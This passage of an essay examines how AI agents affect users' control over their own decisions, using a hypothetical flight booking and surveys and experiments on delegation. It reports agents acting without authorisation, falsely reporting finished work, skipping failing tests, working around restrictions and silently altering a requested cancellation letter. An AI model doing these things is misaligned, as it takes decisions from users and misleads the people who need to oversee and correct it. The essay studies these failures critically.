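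A second reason so much ended up in the last column is that "booking" covers more than filling in forms. An lists the seven stages into which the design theorist Donald Norman divided computer use, only one of which is acting: setting a goal, forming an intention, planning, acting, perceiving what happened, interpreting it, and judging whether it meets the goal. An also describes an older type of agent, which the researcher Michael Lewis called "semi-autonomous", that takes over everything except the goal and the intention. Ines's agent is this type, so it also judged whether the ticket was good enough. The man whose assistant washes him always makes that judgment himself, because he can feel whether the water is too cold.

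### When the agent knows more

With flights, the agent usually has more information than the user, since it can compare hundreds of fares and read all the conditions. Kolt counts this imbalance, which economists call information asymmetry, among the main problems with AI agents. Ines would have had the same problem with a human travel agent, as Ratzka's car owner does with his mechanic.

The agent's information strengthens her decisional autonomy if she gets it in time to use it. If the agent had told her that a refundable ticket cost €58 more and asked whether she might have to cancel, she would have made a choice she didn't know she had. She might have decided better than if she had booked the flight alone.

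The same knowledge weakens her decisional autonomy if the agent uses it to narrow her options before she sees them. If it shows her three flights out of four hundred, she can choose freely among the three without knowing what it left out. Piumsomboon recognises this risk in another of the nine roles, "Choice Architect", in which the AI makes some options easier to notice. The AI has to mark its highlighting as its own, connect it to goals the user has stated, and let the user turn it down or off. These conditions are sensible, but they protect her less when the agent leaves options out, as it did with the other 397 flights.

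An agent can also know a lot about flights without knowing much about Ines. It could know every fare in Europe and still choose wrongly because nobody has told it about her mother. Its expertise is therefore a good reason for her to take its advice, but not to let it choose for her.

### When there is no time to say "slower"

The man who needs help with washing can say "not so hard" while his assistant is scrubbing, but Ines can't correct her agent this way because it finishes before she can object. Kolt doubts that monitoring, one of the usual ways of controlling a human representative, will work well for agents that operate "at unprecedented speed and scale" and make decisions nobody can interpret. The observer's off-switch doesn't help Ines either, because she already owns the ticket by the time she reaches for it.

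This difference weakens her decisional autonomy because it removes the only way of keeping control that works for choices nobody foresaw. She can then only decide more beforehand or undo more afterwards. In Piumsomboon's air traffic example, the manager can do both, because he or she sees the queue first and can reverse a clearance until it goes out. The free hold on the seat would have given Ines the same control, with a day to look at the ticket, but the agent gave up the hold without asking her.

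But the speed is partly a design choice. Software can fill in a form in a second and then wait three days for an answer, and unlike the Stockholm home helpers, it has no other client to get to. Ines can also ask it to search a sixth time without worrying that it will lose patience. The woman who settled for the fifth position of her sofa might have got what she wanted from a machine. So it is harder to correct a fast agent during the task but much easier to have it start over, provided it hasn't yet paid for anything.

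Ines would also want part of the booking process to stay visible instead of having it all reduced to a single click. Bennett and colleagues describe Inman and Ribes's distinction between "seamless" designs, which give people agency by making common operations quick and easy, and "seamful" designs, which let people make up their own minds. Ines would want a seamless way to enter her passport number, but she would want to see at least the refund terms and decide for herself whether to accept them.

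### When the developer also gives instructions

Ratzka's personal assistant takes instructions from one person, while Ines's agent also follows instructions from its developer, most of which she has probably never seen. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a deliberate decision by its developer, separate from what the agent is capable of. So the developer may decide whether Ines is a consultant or only an approver. The user of a personal assistant trains him in how often to ask.

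In this respect the agent is less like a personal assistant than a home care worker, who also answers to an agency. A developer can update the agent overnight, and Ines's standing instruction about marketing emails might then work a little differently, as if she had a new assistant who had read the old one's notes.

The threat of dismissal is also less effective with an AI agent, which doesn't need wages. Vera's assistants know she can give them notice, so they have a reason to take her wishes seriously. Ines can only cancel her subscription, and losing one customer will hardly worry the company. Kolt makes the broader point that incentives and enforcement, which do much to keep human representatives loyal, might fail with AI agents. If the developer also took a commission from the booking site, Ines would have trouble finding out whether that influenced the change in Madrid.

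The developer's role therefore mostly weakens the user's decisional autonomy, and it raises the worry about domination even if the agent never does anything she dislikes. But some of the developer's rules can protect decisions that Ines would want to make herself. For example, a developer might require every agent to stop before paying, or refuse to let it send passport details to an unknown website. Ines may be glad that she didn't have to think of these rules.

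Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or the model behind it. Ines would then know how much the agent might do without her, and she would hear about some changes, but she couldn't learn from the certificate whose interests the agent serves when it picks a flight.

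### Convenience instead of need

Ines could have booked the flight herself in half an hour, and most people who use AI agents are in her position. She is therefore much more like Ratzka's car owner or factory owner than like Ratzka himself. His argument from parity applies to her with hardly any of the complications that intimate and constant help raises, because no one touches her, she can be alone when she likes, and she loses little if the agent breaks down.

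This strengthens her decisional autonomy. Vera is secure because she has two other people to call, and Ines is secure because she can do the task herself. Ines can also check the agent's work by looking up a few flights, which someone who can't use a keyboard might not be able to do. If she enjoys planning trips, she can keep doing that part. Feng and colleagues recommend the collaborator level when people find some value in doing a task themselves, as the cellist does in playing.

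Delegating for convenience has drawbacks, though. A person who needs help with nearly everything has strong reasons to learn how to direct it, and may have trained ten assistants. But someone who delegates to save half an hour has little reason to spend twenty minutes on instructions. Piumsomboon warns that convenience can erode careful reasoning and make people easier to persuade, and cites research linking heavy use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory. If Ines stops booking her own flights for ten years, she may lose the knowledge of what to check, which made her position stronger than Vera's.

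The choice to manage without an agent may also become less realistic. If airlines closed their websites to everyone but agents, for example, Ines would need hers. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that people will increasingly need agents to operate effectively in the modern world, and that they risk a kind of "autocomplete for life". It summarizes the dilemma as "agency without autonomy is empty, and autonomy without agency is impotent", where agency seems to mean the ability to act effectively. Collopy could have said something similar about a resident who can decide everything but get nothing done.

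*Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* points out that for many disabled people, working with others is "not occasional but structural", because it is how they get complex work done at all. Someone who can't type and relies on an assistant to book flights might gain a good deal from an AI agent. She could plan a surprise for that assistant, or look for a job in another city, without anybody watching. For her, the agent would be a substitute in Vera's sense, another helper to turn to. But she couldn't easily check its work by doing the task herself, so the developer's instructions would matter more to her than to Ines.

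### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument about handing decisions to AI began with an Axios report on 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. In it, Mills (2026) wrote that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Supporters of handing over control argue, for example, that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both publicly supported human control,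 without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end, as Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought that more automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software was clearly desirable in many cases and would save lives. But he accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop, for instance to protect jobs or to keep AI from building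 its own successors with too little supervision.

Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that the original reading was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The journalist Lovely objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that replacing people with machines is undemocratic because nobody voted for it. These disagreements concern what Amodei believes and what his company is doing. Ines's trip is a modest test of a separate question, whether the line he draws is a good one.

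Ines's booking falls on the task side, and to that extent the distinction holds. The agent doesn't govern her, because she chose to use it, can tell it to stop, and can do without it next time. A government binds people who never agreed to its decisions, and most of them can't opt out.

But Amodei's line doesn't separate deciding from doing. An agent that completes a whole task also makes the decisions that come up along the way, as Ines's agent did with the refund. This is easy to overlook with driving, because a passenger states the destination and rarely cares which lane the car takes. When designing a cancer drug, however, someone has to decide how much nausea is acceptable in exchange for an extra month of life, and that isn't a detail of execution. Calling something a task indicates who has final authority over it, but gives little indication of how many of the decisions that person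 made.

The line also becomes less sharp when many people use the same agent. Suppose its developer makes non-refundable tickets the default for ten million travellers. Nobody voted for that rule, much as no resident had voted for the 8 p.m. bedtime at Ratzka's institution. The ticket rule is much milder, since a traveller who knows about it can override it, and the developer's staff made it, not the AI. Still, an agent can spread a policy through a whole society by applying it in each task it completes.

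Self-driving cars are a good argument for handing over tasks when everybody wants the same thing, in this case to arrive alive, but a poor guide when people want different things. Mrs White's nurse may well have been right about the risk of another fall, but the decision to stay was still Mrs White's, because she had to weigh that risk against her privacy and her cats. Similarly, no ticket to Lisbon is best for everyone. Ines would have delegated the decision about the refund if she had told the agent to choose whichever ticket it thought best, but she only asked it to book a flight.

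## What studies of AI agents show about users' control

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, health and money, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it. In 41% of the 2,601 answers, people wanted the AI to do "a lot" or all of the task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. For travel, people wanted the AI to do the whole task in 21% of answers. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted it to do the whole task in 10% of answers and none of it in 32%.

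### What people want to keep

Those who were willing to involve AI also described how they would want it to work. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another would let it work alone but wanted to "approve and review major changes". The paper concludes that people often want to hand over execution but keep the final say.

But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable replies explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overruling what the AI did. Some of the other respondents may also want the agent to check with them, since the question didn't mention approval and someone who asks for the cheapest flight may assume she will see it before she pays. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most respondents knew AI well. The survey is therefore good evidence that people who know AI well would delegate a lot, but weaker evidence about which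 decisions they would keep.

It also gives a little support to the view that doing things oneself matters. People who worried more that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. But the link was weak. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.08 of a point less automation, while each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with wanting 0.47 of a point more.

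### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates each spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, send messages and run commands. They used it to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. The documents were made up, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

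The students wanted the agent to ask before acting most strongly for the email, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for every other task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authority rather than that it made a mistake.

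The agent may have stayed within its instructions, because the task was to draft an email and send it. One student acknowledged having asked for this but still wanted to review the text first, explaining that "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had decided to email the professor but had not approved what the email said. Similarly, a woman who asks a human assistant to write to her landlord would probably expect to hear the letter before he posts it.

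Students wanted approval least when the agent checked their assignment, even though more was at stake because they could lose marks for submitting the wrong version. The agent only identified the right file, and the student still had to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people most want to approve actions that can't be undone and that other people will see. That fits the rule for when a helper should ask, because a mistake does more harm if nobody can correct it. But the two tasks differed in several other ways, and everyone did the five tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without a preview, so the students were partly reacting to that design choice.

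### Decisions the user never knew about

The students at least knew that the email had been sent. Eight were surprised that the agent had also saved their schedule as a file, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. An extra file does little harm, but users can't correct a choice they don't know about, whether it is small or large.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected users' complaints on a much larger scale. They used an AI model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It found 6,623 reports of agents carrying out tasks in ways that users hadn't expected, which they sorted into 23 types and seven groups:

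| What went wrong | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | Running on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Not following instructions or plans | Doing something other than the plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| False reports | Saying that a job is done when it isn't | 17.3% |
| Misjudged authority | Taking a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Poor conduct towards the user | Flattery, or more confidence than the evidence allows | 6.8% |
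| Exposed information | Giving out customers' names | 2.5% |
| Meeting a target but not its purpose | Skipping the tests that fail | 1.9% |

The largest group mostly concerns waste and has little to do with who decides. The types that bear most directly on control are ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0% of all reports), departing from the expected or agreed plan (11.5%), misreporting what the agent did (10.3%), doing work outside the task (7.5%) and taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%). Only 1.2% of reports described agents asking when they should have gone ahead.

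These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Coding communities are overrepresented in the posts. People also post about what annoys them, and an unnecessary question may not seem worth a post. Most importantly, the posts can't include complaints about decisions that users never noticed.

Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users about 23 types of failure, and each person read about five of them. The more serious a type of failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking were among those that seemed both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they rated written scenarios. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who had only imagined it.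 But this doesn't show that such failures are easy to notice, because anyone who had experienced one without noticing would have said that it had never happened to them.

False reports do extra damage because users rely on an agent's reports to find its other errors. In one post, a user described learning later that the agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had claimed to. Many users seem aware of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115. In the survey, 63% doubted what agents claimed to be doing, and 74% said they checked the agent's changes by hand.

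Human helpers also make choices without noticing, like the Norwegian nurse who picked up the hairbrush automatically, and some claim to have done work they haven't. But the man whose assistant washes and dresses him can feel the water and see the shirt. A person whose agent edits 15 files may have only its summary, unless she opens the files or reads a log of its actions. If she does that for every task, she takes back much of the work she delegated.

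### Decisions approved without attention

Asking the user to approve each action beforehand should prevent such surprises if she reads the requests. Of the 107 people who answered questions from Salerno and colleagues about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to admit to approving things unread.

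Users who approve requests by default can still be in control. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. A user who approves requests to read a file without scrutiny but checks deletions is exercising delegated autonomy, because she has decided what deserves her attention, like the man who tells his assistant never to ask about socks.

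A user who stops reading an agent's approval requests because they keep coming hasn't decided that she trusts it with deletions. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, for much the same reason that nursing home staff shouldn't treat a resident's silence as a standing instruction.

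A user can read an approval request carefully and still not learn what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Ines would have had the same problem if her agent had shown her a price and a button but not the refund terms. Her human travel agent could also have left them out, but she could have asked him whether there was anything else she should know, and his expression might have given her a clue.

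Standing instructions seem like a good way to reduce requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport, payments and private data. Seven went beyond what the day's tasks required.

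One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. The third group first set rules of their own, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. When the agent asked to take one of the extra actions, people approved it this often:

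| Extra action | Asked about everything | AI reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
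| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column overstates how permissive the rule-setters were, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't get the request. Even when Yan counted every extra action, including those that the rules had blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead among the rule-setters, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes when asked.

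They may still have been paying attention. The people who decided on every action took about eight seconds over each, long enough to read a short description. Many may have been glad to have the agent call the airport, and a person who reads an offer of travel insurance and accepts it has made a decision, even though she hadn't asked for it. It is harder to believe that three quarters of those asked wanted an agent to read their private messages, but the day was simulated, so they had no messages to protect. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

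A simpler explanation for some of the approvals is that people tend to accept what a helper proposes. The assistant who always held up the trousers first relied on the same tendency. A half-asleep man may well say yes to his assistant's twelfth question without listening. But she can see that he is half asleep, and she won't ask him hundreds of questions in a morning, while some users of AI agents face that many requests in a single session.

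All three of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that let the most extra actions through. As in the experiments with electric currents that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, people's sense of control did not reliably reflect how much control they had.

Users who want fewer requests may also have few good options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents with designs from the research literature, found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand is often an AI reviewer, over which the user may have little or no control. A user who switches to the reviewer because she is tired of clicking knows that she has handed over decisions, but not what the reviewer will decide. Olive is in a similar position when her agency decides whom to send.

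### Decisions overridden

An agent can also have a clear instruction and carry out a different one. *When History Overrides Intent* examines a common situation in which a user gives a new instruction because she has changed her mind. In one experiment, each of six AI models discussed a business decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive had removed an employee called Alex. In two of the three versions, the executive broadly maintained that this was right, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the third version, the change of mind went the other way.

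The models produced the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without any earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation had reduced compliance. Of the 197 texts, 71 contained changes that nobody had asked for, usually an apology or a more conciliatory tone.

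Results were worse in a second test, in which a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email that reported this decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or a delay instead. These rates apply to particular model versions and two invented situations, and newer versions may behave differently.

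The next experiment tested whether people would catch such a change. In a fictional investment scenario, 360 American adults worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a startup. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw completely and asked for a letter cancelling their investment. The researchers had scripted the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

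Forty-five of the 60 sent that letter. Seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, so the letter contradicted their decision. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend. Some may have read the letter and been persuaded, while others may have adjusted their wishes to what they had already done, as Harry did when he found himself locked in.

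The figure of 75% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because 26 of 60 participants ended up preferring to suspend even when it simply wrote the cancellation letter. The participants also had no real money at stake, and they could send the letter, hold it or request changes, but not edit it themselves. The experiment does show convincingly how little people noticed. They rated the assistant that had swapped the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had obeyed.

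When the assistant openly questioned the decision or objected to it before writing anything, participants knew that it disagreed with them. Between 47% and 60% of them sent a letter, compared with 88% when the assistant obeyed, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Some of those who sent nothing may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, and others may have found it too much trouble to insist.

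Human helpers override people both openly and secretly. The resident who kicked away her slipper knew what the nurse was doing. The city of Sofia first amended the activists' rules without openly saying so, which is closer to the swapped letter. A personal assistant taking dictation could also soften his employer's angry sentence and hope that nobody minds. But he would know that he was doing it to someone he had to face the next day, and she could dismiss him.

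An assistant can be right to hold a user to an earlier decision. *When History Overrides Intent* also describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, in order to learn the architecture independently. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Like Odysseus, the programmer had given a standing instruction for this situation, whereas the simulated executive had never asked to be held to anything.

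### What a task gives permission to do

Two companies reported similar problems with their own agents in October 2026. OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to do much more than anyone had meant. Anthropic described Claude working around restrictions it met during a task instead of stopping. Each company chose what to disclose and how to describe it, and neither reported how often ordinary users' agents do the same. But their accounts confirm that careless instructions from users don't fully explain the behaviour in the Reddit complaints.

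In both accounts, the agents acted as though being given a task authorized them to do whatever would complete it. Suppose Vera asks her assistant to collect her prescription and he finds the pharmacy closed. He has permission to go there, speak for her and pay, but Vera doesn't need to tell him that he can't climb in through a window. If he did, he would override the pharmacist's decision to lock up and do something in Vera's name that she had never decided on.

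People sometimes stretch their authority in this way. Mrs White's aide might think that her job of keeping the apartment clean entitles her to throw out the newspapers. But most human helpers have learned over a lifetime what other people take for granted, and they know they may have to answer for a break-in. With an agent, someone has to put more of these limits into words or build them into the software. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. An agent may be technically allowed to delete any file on a computer, but a user who asks it to tidy up her holiday photos intends to let it delete very few files.
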